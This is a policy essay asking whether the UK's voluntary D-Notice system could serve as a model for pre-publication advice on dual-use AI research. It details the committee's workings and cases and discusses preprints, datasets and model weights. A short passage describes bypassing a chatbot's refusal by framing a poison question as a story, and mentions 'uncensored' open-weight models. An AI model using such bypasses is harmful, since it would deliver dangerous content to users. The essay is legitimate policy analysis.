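# Voluntary Pre-Publication Notices for Dual-Use AI Research: Could a D-Notice Committee Work?

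## What is a D-Notice, and what would an AI version ask of researchers?

A D-Notice is advice from a joint committee of senior civil servants and media representatives, asking the British media not to publish certain details on national security grounds. It has no legal force, and editors decide for themselves what to publish. The system dates from 1912. Since 2015 it has officially been called the DSMA-Notice system, after the Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee that runs it, but the older name is still common. AI researchers and companies face a similar problem to editors, because some of what they publish for good reasons could also help someone do serious harm.

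### Advice about a detail

The DSMA Committee's five *Standing notices* are public and cover military operations and plans; weapon systems; special forces and intelligence work; sensitive sites; and the identities of people in sensitive jobs and their families. The first, *Military Operations, Plans & Capabilities*, contains a statement of purpose, a list of topics such as operational movements and current tactics, and a request that editors and journalists consult the Committee's Secretary before disclosing such material. The Secretary, currently a retired army brigadier, gives an opinion on how this general wording applies to a particular story, but he has no authority to give a ruling.

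The advice can be very narrow. According to the DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026), a journalist had discovered that armed forces personnel at Faslane, Northwood, Menwith Hill and other sensitive bases were uploading their runs to the fitness app Strava, which exposed them and their families to blackmail. He planned to publish everything except the personal information. When he asked for advice, the Secretary's office advised him to leave out anything that could reveal physical or electronic access to the bases. In the same period, a defence editor planned to report that British special forces had been involved in the American operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that American special forces aircraft had landed at RAF Fairford in England. The office had no concern about the aircraft but advised against speculating about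 the British troops.

The DSMA Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the Committee does not issue notices for particular incidents. At most, the Secretary draws an editor's attention to one of the five existing notices. The document therefore rejects the phrase "slapping a D-Notice on" a story, which people still use as if a notice could stop publication. Headlines have encouraged that idea, including Statewatch's *MoD serves news outlets with D notice over surveillance leaks* from 2013.

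That account is slightly simplified, because the DSMA Committee's *How the system works* also provides for a confidential letter to all editors about a specific matter, and an editor might reasonably use the old phrase for one. Such letters are rare. The DSMA Committee (2024) recorded one in six months, about a possible British evacuation from Lebanon. The DSMA Committee (2026) recorded none between late October 2025 and mid-April 2026, compared with 52 requests for advice, only 19 of which came from the media. The letter is still only advice. The DSMA Committee says that it and its Secretary have no powers "except those of argument and persuasion."

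Two rules limit what the Secretary may advise against publishing. Political or official embarrassment is not a valid reason to advise against publication. The advice also does not apply to information that is already widely available, a rule known as the public-domain test. The DSMA Committee's *About the system* lists factors such as earlier publication by major newspapers or broadcasters and prominence on the main search engines, so a line on an obscure website does not automatically count. A government department worried about a television documentary showing film of classified decontamination work after the 2018 Salisbury poisonings, but the film met the test because it had been on the internet for more than eight years.

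### Between an editor's judgement and a court order

Pre-publication review means examining a work for possible harm before publication, whether the result is advice or an order. Prior restraint is a legal order that forbids publication in advance, as opposed to punishment afterwards. A D-Notice involves pre-publication review without prior restraint, which places it between a publisher's own judgement and a court order.

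Some AI researchers have already withheld material or consulted government before publishing. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how public posts can sway the sources that AI search tools cite, and the researchers decided for themselves to withhold their templates for generating such posts. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) examines AI-driven worms, which are programs that spread themselves from one computer to the next. Before publication, the researchers described their findings to several Canadian government bodies, and those conversations shaped their plans for review and for access to the work. This is close to what a British defence correspondent does when he rings the Secretary, except that the researchers had no standing committee to ring.

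The High Court case *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) shows the other end, a binding court order. Someone working for the British government had mistakenly released a dataset on more than 33,000 Afghans who had applied for relocation to Britain. In September 2023 a judge granted a super-injunction, which forbids people to disclose either the information or the order's existence. It bound everyone who knew of it and lasted nearly two years. Mr Justice Chamberlain warned of a "scrutiny vacuum" while the government committed several billion pounds without public debate. He lifted the order after an official review removed the basis for it by concluding that merely appearing in the dataset was unlikely to make someone a target. The DSMA Committee also complains that injunctions tend to stop a whole story when officials often want only a name taken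 out.

American law restricts such orders much more tightly, which matters because many leading AI companies are American. Daniel Baracskay's entry on prior restraint in the First Amendment Encyclopedia describes a strong constitutional presumption against these orders. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that newspapers could continue publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government may still prosecute a publisher after publication.

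Advice from a committee that includes officials can be coercive even if it is called voluntary. The Committee says that a voluntary system cannot, by definition, be censorship, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the US Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had engaged in informal censorship by sending book distributors lists of objectionable titles and requesting their cooperation. An AI committee would therefore have to be voluntary in practice, with no penalty for researchers who decline.

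### Which research is dual-use?

Research of this kind is usually called "dual-use", a term with a narrow and a broad sense. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. In the narrow sense, used by arms control and export control specialists, it means technology with both civilian and military uses. Others use it for anything with a good or harmless purpose and a harmful second use that its makers did not intend. Regulators differ in a similar way, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 42 countries, uses the narrow definition, while American rules on pathogen research extend to threats to public health, crops and the environment.

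The broad sense suits AI better because it covers non-military misuse, such as ransomware. In this sense, dual-use research is research done for legitimate ends whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. That definition covers a great deal. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, the terrorist organisation ISIS once made Toyota pick-up trucks its vehicle of choice, yet nobody proposed reviewing truck designs before publication. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accepts that scientific knowledge is commonly dual-use and recommends release controls only for exceptionally dangerous procedural information. This is close to the British practice of focusing on sensitive details rather than whole subjects.

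### What "publishing" means in AI

An editor can remove a line from a newspaper story, but AI research reaches the public in at least five forms, and not all of them can be edited that way.

The most familiar is the preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the site arXiv, before or without peer review. A preprint is fairly easy to divide, because authors can publish the finding and leave out the appendix with the working procedure. It is hard to recall, because arXiv keeps earlier versions available after authors withdraw a paper, and readers have their own copies by then.

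Researchers can also release only part of their code. The worm researchers plan to release their test environment but limit whatever would materially help an attacker. The value of withholding code depends on how hard it is to rebuild from the paper's description, and rebuilding it has been getting easier. Boulanin and colleagues noted in 2025 that language models had made it possible to conduct a cyberattack without writing any code.

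The publisher of a dataset, a collection of examples used to train or test a model, can delete the dangerous entries or give the full set only to people it has checked. Once the full set is public, it is as hard to recall as a paper. Part of the Afghan dataset appeared on a Facebook page more than a year after its release, and the court responded by forbidding people to talk about it.

An evaluation report describes what testers found a model able or willing to do, including things it should not do. Testers can often state the result and hold back the questions and answers that prove it, though this makes them somewhat less credible. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can also fix the weakness and then let the testers publish in full. But a company may be eager to hold back an unflattering result, so an AI committee would badly need an equivalent of the British rule on embarrassment.

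Model weights are the hard case. They are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how a model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Nobody can look through those numbers, find the ones that hold the knowledge of a nerve agent and delete them as an editor would delete a name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists methods that make a model reliably "unlearn" a dangerous ability among the things to develop. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, but has to do so long before release, before a notice about publication would come up.

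No one can take back released weights, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, calls open-weight releases irreversible because people run the copies on their own machines and can remove the safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes thousands of advanced models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people have deliberately "uncensored" in this way. So the British request to print the story but drop the detail has no good equivalent for weights. A committee could only ask a company to release the model later, release it to fewer people, or keep the weights and offer the model as an online service that the company can still change or switch off.

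### Four kinds of hazardous information

Each British notice covers one subject area. A set of notices for AI research might start with four.

Biological and chemical design is the area closest to the British model. Programs that search for new medicines normally screen out toxic molecules, but someone can reverse that criterion to make them search for poisons. Boulanin and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment showing that AI could design new toxic molecules. A notice might ask researchers doing such work to report the danger but omit the settings and the list of molecules. For many tools, though, a notice would come late. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, 61.5% of those are fully open-source, and only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. Under a public-domain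 test, advice could not cover what those tools already make widely available.

Methods for finding software flaws pose a different problem, because defenders need the same information as attackers. If a tool finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's booking software, the supplier needs the details to fix it, but a thief could use them to break in first. Once the flaw is fixed, the secret loses most of its value, so the committee may only need to ask researchers to delay publication.

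A notice might also cover training methods that speed up capabilities. Suppose a laboratory found a way to build a model as able as today's best at a tenth of the cost. Publishing the method would not directly hurt anyone, but it could let many more groups, some of them careless or hostile, build powerful systems sooner. This is an example of what Boulanin and colleagues call structural risk, which is harm from the way AI progress reshapes economies and the balance of power. They report that experts disagree widely about how serious the various risks are. Such methods are the weakest candidate for a notice because a Secretary could not identify a particular person or building that a sentence puts in danger. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide these methods, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company was withholding one for safety or to protect a trade secret.

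The remaining kind is ways to remove safeguards. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison, but explain it when the user puts the question inside a certain story. If a researcher publishes the story word for word, the company can block it, but anyone can try it until then. If the model is open-weight, the company's fix won't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

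The four leave gaps. Manipulating AI search results, for example, fits none of them comfortably. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* gives reasons for publishing that would have been worth discussing with a Secretary. It argues that firms already sell this kind of manipulation, that the measurements are more useful to defenders than to manipulators who can buy the know-how, and that silence would leave platforms and policymakers unable to judge the problem. The first argument is roughly the public-domain test.

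### What researchers would give up

An AI notice modelled on the British system would ask researchers to consult someone before posting work on a listed subject. It would also ask them to consider omitting, delaying or restricting the part that would most help an attacker. Researchers could decline either request.

An AI version would ask more of researchers than a D-Notice asks of editors. An editor can drop an agent's name and still have a story, but a scientist who omits the method removes what colleagues need to check the result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a review committee with named members, warns that an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity" if nobody settles who decides and by what criteria. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns instead that dangerous information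 may be impossible to contain once it spreads, and that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for some risks, especially biological ones. Both can be right. A laboratory can publish a withheld finding later but cannot make a published one secret again. However, withholding a finding also keeps it from people who would use it for defence.

The British arrangement also may well not work elsewhere. The DSMA Committee mentions a 2010 survey of 15 countries that found nothing comparable in any of them, and it describes national approaches to disclosure as rooted in culture and law. If that is correct, an AI committee could copy the notices word for word and achieve very little. So it matters why British editors follow advice that nobody enforces, and whether AI companies and researchers would have the same reasons to follow an AI committee's advice.

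## How does the UK committee handle a story?

On individual stories, editors deal with the Secretary or one of his two deputies, not the full Committee. The Committee meets in spring and autumn to agree the wording of the notices and to question the Secretary about the advice he has given in the previous six months.

### Who sits on the Committee

The Director General Security Policy at the Ministry of Defence (MoD) chairs the Committee. In 2026 that is Paul Wyatt. The other official members come from the MoD, the Home Office, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the Cabinet Office.

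Media members outnumber officials on the DSMA Committee by more than three to one. The usual figure given for media members is seventeen, but the current membership list has nineteen besides the vice-chair. They come from the BBC, ITV, Sky News, national papers such as The Times and the Mail on Sunday, the Belfast News Letter, the technology site The Register and the book trade. Trade bodies and broadcasters nominate most of them. According to the News Media Association's *DA-Notice System Relaunched* (2015), the industry members sit independently of the organisations that recommend them. They choose their own chair, who is also vice-chair of the whole Committee, and usually meet separately an hour before the full Committee meeting. The current vice-chair is John Battle, head of legal and compliance at the broadcaster ITN.

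A department that wants to add or change a notice sends a draft to the media members, and it cannot issue the text as a D-Notice unless they agree. The press has negotiated the system's terms from the start. According to the DSMA Committee's *History*, press representatives obtained an assurance in August 1912 that the arrangement would concern only matters that really affected the national interest. Later that year, officials wanted to extend it to secrets that had reached newspapers from outside government. The press agreed on condition that each department appoint a referee whom editors could consult, and that editors stay free to criticise policy. The modern Secretary does much the same job as those referees.

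The Secretary, Brigadier Geoffrey Dodds, is a civil servant paid from the MoD's budget, but he formally serves both sides, and the vice-chair helps choose him. His two part-time deputies are retired naval officers. In each four-week period, Dodds is on duty for two weeks and each deputy for one, so one person is on call at any hour.

In *How the DSMA balances security and privacy with press freedom*, Dodds, a former Royal Engineer, told the journalist Peter Ray Allison that he has no specialist cyber background but knows how government works and has learned something about how the media work. He can manage without deep technical knowledge because the secrets mostly belong to the government, and some department can explain them to him. The secretary of an AI committee would often have no such department to consult, because the dangerous result would belong to a company or a university.

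### The five standing notices

In 1971 the Committee cancelled all its existing D-Notices and replaced them with standing ones. The idea was to give editors enough general guidance to decide for themselves whether to publish a story, drop it or ask for advice. There were twelve at first, one of them at the request of the Australian government. By 2000 the Committee had cut them to five, which the DSMA Committee now publishes under these titles:

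1. *Military Operations, Plans & Capabilities* covers British plans, current operations and capabilities, including the technology and methods of military cyber activity.
2. *Nuclear & Non-Nuclear Weapon Systems & Equipment* covers details that would help an adversary develop counter-measures or strike first.
3. *Military, Counter-Terrorism Forces, Special Forces and Intelligence Agency Operations*, to shorten a very long title, covers classified information about how these units work, and about encryption, data protection and cyber operations.
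4. *Physical Property and Assets* covers sensitive British and NATO installations that someone might monitor, attack or disrupt.
5. *Personnel and their Families who work in Sensitive Positions* covers information that reveals who such people are, where they are or how to contact them.

All five notices aim to prevent "inadvertent" disclosure. The word implies that an editor does not want to do damage and may not realise that a detail is dangerous.

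The notices are less precise about what they protect. The DSMA Committee takes national security to mean the security and well-being of the United Kingdom, its overseas territories, its citizens and its system of government, and adds that British governments have traditionally left the term undefined. That definition alone would let officials object to almost anything. Most of the limits come from the five subject lists and the rule that embarrassment is not a reason to object.

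### From a phone call to a decision

The DSMA Committee's *How does the DSMA-Notice Secretary know when his advice is needed?* describes several ways a request can start. A newsroom may call to ask whether certain details in a story it plans to run are sensitive. An intelligence agency may alert the Secretary that a television company has been filming something that could expose the agency's agents. Or the Secretary may learn that a book about the SAS, a British special forces regiment, is about to come out.

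The Secretary then asks the department concerned what harm the details could do and considers whether one of the five notices applies. If one does, he tells the editor which details are the problem and may suggest a way to avoid it. The DSMA Committee's *What action does the Secretary take?* gives the example of pixelating faces in a photograph. If the editor and the department disagree, he negotiates between them so that as much of the story as possible can be published. He may advise only on national security, so an editor worried about libel or good taste has to ask someone else.

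The editor can accept all, part or none of the advice. The DSMA Committee says the Secretary takes no further action if an editor deliberately publishes the detail.

The DSMA Committee discussed a case in November 2025 that went more or less as the procedure intends. After the group Palestine Action broke into the air base RAF Brize Norton that June, investigative journalists photographed weak points around the edges of RAF airfields, where there were flimsy fences or only vegetation. The Secretary advised against publishing the weak points or their locations, because they could help someone repeat the break-in and families live inside the perimeters. The editor ran the article but withheld the airfields' names and locations and the vulnerable sections of the pictures. Readers could presumably still learn that the RAF was guarding its aircraft badly, and the system is not supposed to prevent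 that kind of embarrassment.

In another case from the same meeting, a journalist had written about how the intelligence agencies gathered the material behind allegations that two British nationals had spied for China. The failure to prosecute them had attracted considerable public interest. The Secretary advised the journalist not to publish any of the methods. He accepted this after another draft and further comment, and the article never appeared. Advice about details can therefore stop a whole article if those details are its main subject.

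The two sides of the Committee have also disagreed about when an editor needs to ask for advice. In May 2015 the media side argued that a journalist did not need advice if an official had supplied or confirmed the information. The official side thought the journalist should still ask whenever the subject fell within the notices. According to the DSMA Committee's record, the chairman accepted that the two views were difficult to reconcile and asked the Secretary to survey the government's own guidance on naming officials. That November the Committee heard that guidance varied between departments, which made it hard for the Secretary to say clearly whose personal details needed protection.

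### Confidential talks and confidential letters

An editor who asks for advice describes unpublished work to someone the MoD pays, so the system depends on a guarantee that all such discussions are confidential. The Committee is not subject to freedom of information law. It does publish its minutes and half-yearly figures, but its recent accounts of cases leave out the journalists' names.

The guarantee has a weak point because the Secretary usually has to ask a department about the sensitive detail, and the department may then work out that a story is coming. This might worry an editor because, after the leak of Afghan applicants' data, the government went to court even though one journalist had taken the Secretary's advice not to publish. In November 2025 the Secretary made a point of telling the DSMA Committee that his office had given its advice in the normal way and had played no part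 in the later discussions or the application for an injunction. If journalists came to think that a call to the Secretary could bring an injunction, many would presumably stop calling.

The rare confidential letters to all editors are called supplementary notices. The Secretary consults the department concerned, then sends the letter by email and through the networks of the Press Association and the Society of Editors. Its heading marks it as not for publication, broadcast or use on social media. The DSMA Committee reports that the office drafted one between October 2025 and April 2026 but did not issue it.

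A letter with so many recipients is hard to keep secret. The Secretary sent out two after the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury. *Revealed*, published by Spinwatch, a campaigning group that regards the system as state censorship, disclosed the contents of both. Such a leak is awkward when the letter asks editors not to name someone. It would be worse if the letter warned every AI laboratory about a particular dangerous technique, because any careless or hostile reader would learn where to look.

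### Three stories from the spring 2026 minutes

The minutes of 30 April 2026 give two examples of the system working well and one of it hardly working at all. The first concerns the defence editor's draft about RAF Fairford and the operation against Nicolás Maduro. The adviser relied on the third notice in advising the editor not to speculate about British troops. This kind of advice is practical because the adviser can give it without confirming or denying the claim.

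The Strava story involved two notices. The journalist had already addressed the concern of the fifth by leaving out the runners' personal information. The Secretary's advice about access to the bases came under the fourth. A Secretary is probably most useful when, as here, their different background helps them spot a danger the journalist has missed.

The public-domain test covers only information that is "widely" in the public domain, so it did not rule out advice on the runs, even though they were on a public app. The same applies to the airfield story, where Google Earth showed some of the weak points. The DSMA Committee's *Terms & conditions* describes a range, from information that anyone can easily get from many sources to information from a single source that takes "prodigious effort and ingenuity" to find. The Secretary decides where each case falls. Thousands of separate running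 routes are public in a weak sense, but an article that picks out the ones inside submarine bases and listening stations saves an adversary the work of searching for them.

The test is much less flexible about publication abroad. British and American special forces often work together, and the MoD does not release the personal details of its own personnel. Dodds told Allison that if those details are published in the United States, they count as widely available and he can no longer advise the British media to leave them out. A British committee for AI would constantly face this problem, because so much of the research first appears on servers that anyone in the world can read.

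The handling of the Salisbury documentary went wrong well before anyone applied the test. According to the DSMA Committee, the production company had invited every relevant department to contribute about 15 months earlier, and one had declined. During the final edits, that department became alarmed about the decontamination film, and the Home Office asked the Secretary's office for advice on its behalf. But the department considered its concern too sensitive to explain even to the Secretary's office, which therefore had nothing to tell the producers. It later turned out that members of the armed forces had shot the film and that it had long been online. Channel 4 has since broadcast the documentary, and the Secretary has briefed the department's staff on how to use the system.

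A frank conversation at the start would probably have settled the matter in an afternoon, because someone would have looked for the film online. An adviser can help only as much as the people holding the secret allow. AI companies might be just as reluctant as that department to describe a dangerous result to an outsider, especially if the result were also worth a lot of money.

The two successes also call for some caution, since the Secretary chose them himself and the minutes don't record what either journalist later printed. The accounts from November 2025 are better evidence because they include the outcomes.

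### About two requests a week

The office receives few requests. It had 40 in the half-year to April 2025, 59 in the next half-year and 52 in the half-year to April 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 65. The table breaks down the last two periods using DSMA Committee figures.

| | April to October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asked** | | | |
| Media | 21 | 19 | 40 |
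| Government officials | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| Members of the public | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| Total | 59 | 52 | 111 |
| **Selected subjects** | | | |
| Special forces | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Intelligence agencies | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| The D-Notice system itself | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Cyber | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 40 of the 111 requests, little more than a third, came from the media. Nearly a fifth of the requests were about the D-Notice system itself. The Secretary told the April 2026 meeting that fewer of the requests now concerned matters of substance, and the media members were surprised that there had not been more.

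The decline from older figures looks steep, partly because of what the office was counting. The DSMA Committee reported 138 enquiries and requests in the half-year to May 2015, but 64 of them were about the system itself, which was then under review. Without those, the total was 74, compared with 38 in the latest period. The figures don't show why the number fell. Journalists may have learned the notices well enough to manage alone, there may have been fewer relevant stories, or more journalists may be publishing without asking.

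The absence of cyber requests matters most for AI, because it means the British system has almost no recent experience with the subject closest to AI research. Nobody made a request even though the Committee had told the Secretary to monitor the subject and report on it at every meeting. One reason may be that the notices are narrow, covering cyber operations and methods that bear on Britain's own defence and security. A researcher who found a flaw in commercial software would probably fall outside them.

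### Why an official still chairs the Committee

In June 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance, the MoD's most senior civil servant commissioned an independent review of the system. Anthony Forster, vice-chancellor of the University of Essex, led a team that included Peter Preston, a former editor of The Guardian, and Peter Wright, editor emeritus at Associated Newspapers. They finished in March 2015 and concluded that the system was worth keeping.

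According to the DSMA Committee's *What were the recommendations of the DPBAC and DA-Notice Review?*, the review also recommended a new name, clearer notices, members from digital media and the intelligence agencies, more promotion, better accountability for the Secretary's office and a fairer split of the costs between three departments. Most of these changes were adopted in full or in part, although rewording the notices took until February 2017. The review also suggested that responsibility for the system might eventually move from the MoD to the National Security Council in the Cabinet Office, but the government put that off.

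It refused outright to appoint an independent chair. One reason was that the chair should be a senior official whose own job was closely aligned with the Committee's work. The other was that an independent chair might turn an advisory body into an arbitration body, which hears both sides and decides who is right. An editor who loses an argument with the Secretary can still publish. If a respected outsider had considered the dispute and sided with the department, publishing would look more like defiance of a ruling, even without any penalty. Editors might then prefer not to ask for advice. Dodds similarly told Allison that no journalist would speak to him if he could impose sanctions.

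The argument is reasonable but not decisive. The chair's main job is to run two meetings a year, and the Committee could have kept an outsider away from individual disputes. Keeping an official can also make the Committee look less independent. The government pays for the whole system, the MoD provides the chair, and the Committee meets in the MoD's building. In November 2015, a few months after the relaunch, the Secretary told the DSMA Committee that critics still called his advice "official". When he denied that D-Notices had covered up child abuse by powerful people, conspiracy theorists often took the denial as confirmation.

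## Why do editors follow advice they may ignore?

### The bargain of 1912

Before the First World War, British officials wanted a law to stop newspapers printing naval and military secrets. The newspapers resisted, and the D-Notice system was the compromise. *Secrecy and the Media* (Wilkinson, 2009), the system's official history, traces the argument back to the 1880s. Nicholas Wilkinson ran the D-Notice Committee from 1999 to 2004.

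The government drafted a bill in 1905, and a go-between wrote to nearly 200 editors, most of whom said they favoured legislation. But in February 1908, at a conference on a later draft, the secretary of the Newspaper Proprietors' Association unexpectedly read out a paper condemning it. In 1910 the same go-between interviewed seventeen leading editors and reported that the press would probably not welcome a bill. Officials noticed that journalists nearly always agreed that some control was necessary, then objected when they saw the proposed powers in detail.

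In 1911 newspapers published more sensitive material, including the defences of forts on the east coast. R. H. Brade, an assistant secretary at the War Office, then opened informal talks with the newspapers' owners, which led to a joint committee of officials and press representatives. The original agreement was stricter than today's because the press promised to act on every decision the committee made, though there was no penalty for breaking the promise. In return, the press representatives kept their freedom to criticise policy and insisted that officials must not use the arrangement to spread false information. They pressed hardest for equal treatment of every newspaper.

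Officials regarded the voluntary agreement as second best. Seely, Churchill and colleagues (1913), a group of ministers and officials reporting on wartime censorship, called the understanding "a great advance on the previous position" and recommended giving it a fair trial. They also wanted a censorship bill ready for the outbreak of war. They would have preferred a friendly agreement backed by law, because one without penalties might collapse in a crisis, when the country most needed it. But they expected that pushing for the law in peacetime would fail and destroy the agreement. Brade warned that any mention of a bill would end the joint committee.

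The early requests mostly worked. When the army rehearsed embarking troops at Southampton, it asked newspapers not to describe the exercise, and they complied, with one unimportant exception. The joint committee also asked the press not to report that men were working overtime on urgent naval and mapping work, and newspapers complied with that request too, with two exceptions.

So editors had a reason to cooperate largely regardless of a request's merits, because the likely alternative to the voluntary system was a censorship law. That reason is weaker today because Britain already has plenty of secrecy law alongside the voluntary system, so editors' cooperation must now depend more on other reasons.

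### What editors gain by holding back

Editors usually give up little by following the advice. Brade (1913) promised that officials would never ask an editor to withhold news unless it was "really of a secret nature", and later Secretaries seem to have made such requests fairly sparingly. In the early 1990s the Secretary, Rear Admiral William Higgins, received about 100 inquiries a year. According to Statewatch's *UK: D-Notice review*, only about a dozen times a year did he urge editors not to publish. After the other inquiries, editors presumably went ahead with their stories.

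Officials also make their requests more believable by limiting them. Wilkinson (2011), in *National security, secrecy and the media*, argues that governments protect their real secrets better if they don't try to suppress information that many insiders regard as unimportant. An editor who has already agreed to leave out harmless details will be harder to persuade the next time.

Most editors also don't want to get anyone killed. Alan Rusbridger edited The Guardian in 2013, when it published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence. As he explained in Declassified Australia's *Revealed: Secret Plans to Introduce Media Censorship in Australia* (2025), the documents contained agents' names and material on legitimate intelligence work, but the newspaper was interested only in mass surveillance. It could leave out the names without losing anything it wanted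 to print. Even so, he called consulting the Committee "the least worst option". He preferred the American practice of sitting down with an agency's own officer, because the British Secretary would not be an expert on the documents.

The media side's veto over the notices probably helps too, though it is hard to say how much. Editors are following categories that their own colleagues approved, and the DSMA Committee says the media side proposed the most recent revision. But the veto covers only the notices' general wording. A reporter arguing with the Secretary about one paragraph cannot use it, and may never have met anyone who can. The veto may have mattered more in 1912, when the owners' associations could speak for almost every newspaper in the country. An AI committee would need people who could similarly make commitments on behalf of companies and universities.

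Confidentiality lets journalists ask for advice safely. Brade's procedure required an official in each department to treat every editor's query as confidential, and later governments followed the same principle. UK Parliament's *Security Services* records a defence minister telling MPs that the Secretary had advised amendments to 36 books since 1967. The minister refused to name any of them. Peter Greste, a former journalist who wants a similar committee in Australia, told Declassified Australia that reporters there can break the law just by having a secret document. Calling the police or a ministry to ask whether the document is dangerous could then start an investigation.

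The guarantee depends largely on the person who gives it. Declassified Australia's *Lifting the Secrecy Around Plans to Censor Journalists* (2026) describes a briefing that Dodds gave Australian officials in November 2022. He told them that the British police accept the confidentiality of his conversations with journalists, and that he does not have to submit evidence from them. But there could be exceptions if the credibility of the Secretary or the system was at stake. The threshold "is in the mind of the duty adviser", he said, and no document governs it. British journalists apparently find this good enough, but researchers would have less reason to accept it from a new committee.

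Dodds thinks journalists would stop talking to him if he had any sanction. That explains why they ask for his advice, but not why they follow it, since advice without a penalty is easy to reject. Editors follow it because, once they have asked, they can no longer publish a dangerous detail by accident. They know what the danger is supposed to be, and if they print the detail and someone is hurt, they can't say they weren't told.

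### Friends, rivals and lawyers

Specialist reporters need officials to keep talking to them. Statewatch's *N Ireland: the D-Notice System*, written in the 1990s, warned that publishers who ignored the advice might find off-the-record briefings hard to get. It considered this risk as effective as a threat of prosecution.

Files that the Australian government released under its freedom of information law offer some support for that. Klarenberg and Evans (2025) reported on them in *Files Expose Britain's Secret D-Notice Censorship Regime* for The Grayzone, an American website hostile to Western intelligence agencies. The files include the 36-page British review of the system from 2015. As Klarenberg and Evans quote it, contact with senior officials in Britain is confined to a "limited number of trusted journalists and media organisations". A defence correspondent with that access could lose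 it. But neither source gives an example of a journalist who was shut out after rejecting advice, so how often it happens is unknown.

Goodwill can also matter without any threat. Richard Norton-Taylor of The Guardian wrote in a review of the official history that personal friendships were "crucial" to a system with no legal force (reposted by Melon Farmers, a website about censorship, 2009). An Australian police official who attended Dodds's briefing thought much the same, crediting relationships with the media built up over decades. These relationships may be the hardest part of the system for another country or industry to copy.

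An editor also cares what his competitors will do. British officials argued about this when they discussed the new arrangement in 1912. Lord Esher, a member of the group studying censorship, could not see how a newspaper would benefit from passing up important information. He said some papers had built their circulation on secrets. Sir Graham Greene of the Admiralty replied that newspapers were very jealous of one another but understood the advantage of a common policy. If they all refused news leaked from naval bases, the people supplying it would tend to stop.

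Equal treatment makes that common policy easier to accept, and it is one reason the Secretary sends his rare confidential letters to all editors. The Committee has not always treated editors equally. In 1952 the government recommended withholding certain D-Notices from the Daily Worker, the Communist Party's newspaper, in case their contents reached the Soviet Union. But advice on a single story is private, so an editor who drops a detail usually can't tell whether a rival has the same story or has received the same advice.

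An editor who rejects the advice still faces possible legal action, because the department concerned can go to court or the police. Officials have raised this possibility from the beginning. Around 1912 the Director of Public Prosecutions personally warned an editor that the Official Secrets Act might be used against him. A century later Rusbridger got a similar message over the Snowden documents. He told Declassified Australia that officials made it clear they would try to stop The Guardian from publishing if it did not cooperate.

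The threat of prosecution explains less than it seems to, because following the Secretary's advice does not protect an editor from it. In 1970 the Sunday Telegraph published a confidential British report on the Nigerian civil war after the then Secretary had said that no D-Notice applied. The government prosecuted the newspaper, its editor and two other men anyway, and a jury acquitted them all. When Australian police asked Dodds in 2022 whether favourable advice would be a defence under the Official Secrets Act, he answered that there was "no legal basis for this".

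### A holding-back condition

These motives can be put together in a simple inequality. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. An editor omits a detail if

(1 − q)h + r + pL > G

Here *q* is the chance that someone else will publish the detail anyway, and *h* is the weight the editor gives to the harm from publication. Holding back prevents that harm only if nobody else publishes, so its expected benefit is (1 − q)h. The value of good relations with officials is *r*. If *p* is the probability of legal trouble from printing and *L* is the resulting loss, the expected legal loss is *pL*. Weighing against holding back is *G*, everything the editor gains by printing the detail, including its value to readers. The editor has to judge that value, because Dodds told the Australians that the public interest is "of no concern when issuing advice".

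Suppose h = 6, r = 2, pL = 1 and G = 3. The left side is then 6(1 − q) + 3, which is greater than 3 whenever q is below 1. The editor holds back even if it is 95% likely that somebody else will publish, because good relations and legal risk together equal the gain from printing, and any chance of preventing harm makes the left side larger. The two sides are equal at q = 1, which is roughly the situation the public-domain test covers.

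Changing the numbers gives quite different editors:

| Situation | h | r | pL | G | Holds back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National paper, minor detail | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | q is below 1 |
| British outlet with no official contacts | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | q is below 2/3 |
| Foreign website with no official contacts or British legal risk | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | q is below 1/2 |
| National paper, important detail | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 | q is below 1/2 |
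| National paper, the detail is the whole story | 6 | 2 | 1 | 10 | never |

The foreign website's editors care about the harm as much as the national paper's editors do. They publish sooner because they have no relationship to protect and no reason to fear a British court. Many AI researchers dealing with a British committee would be in the same position.

The table also shows why narrow requests matter. Asking an editor to leave out a name keeps *G* small, but asking them to leave out the article's main point can make *G* too large for the other terms to outweigh. Officials can also raise *h* by explaining the danger convincingly. When a department refuses to explain itself even to the Secretary, as one did over the Salisbury documentary, the editor has little reason to give *h* a high value.

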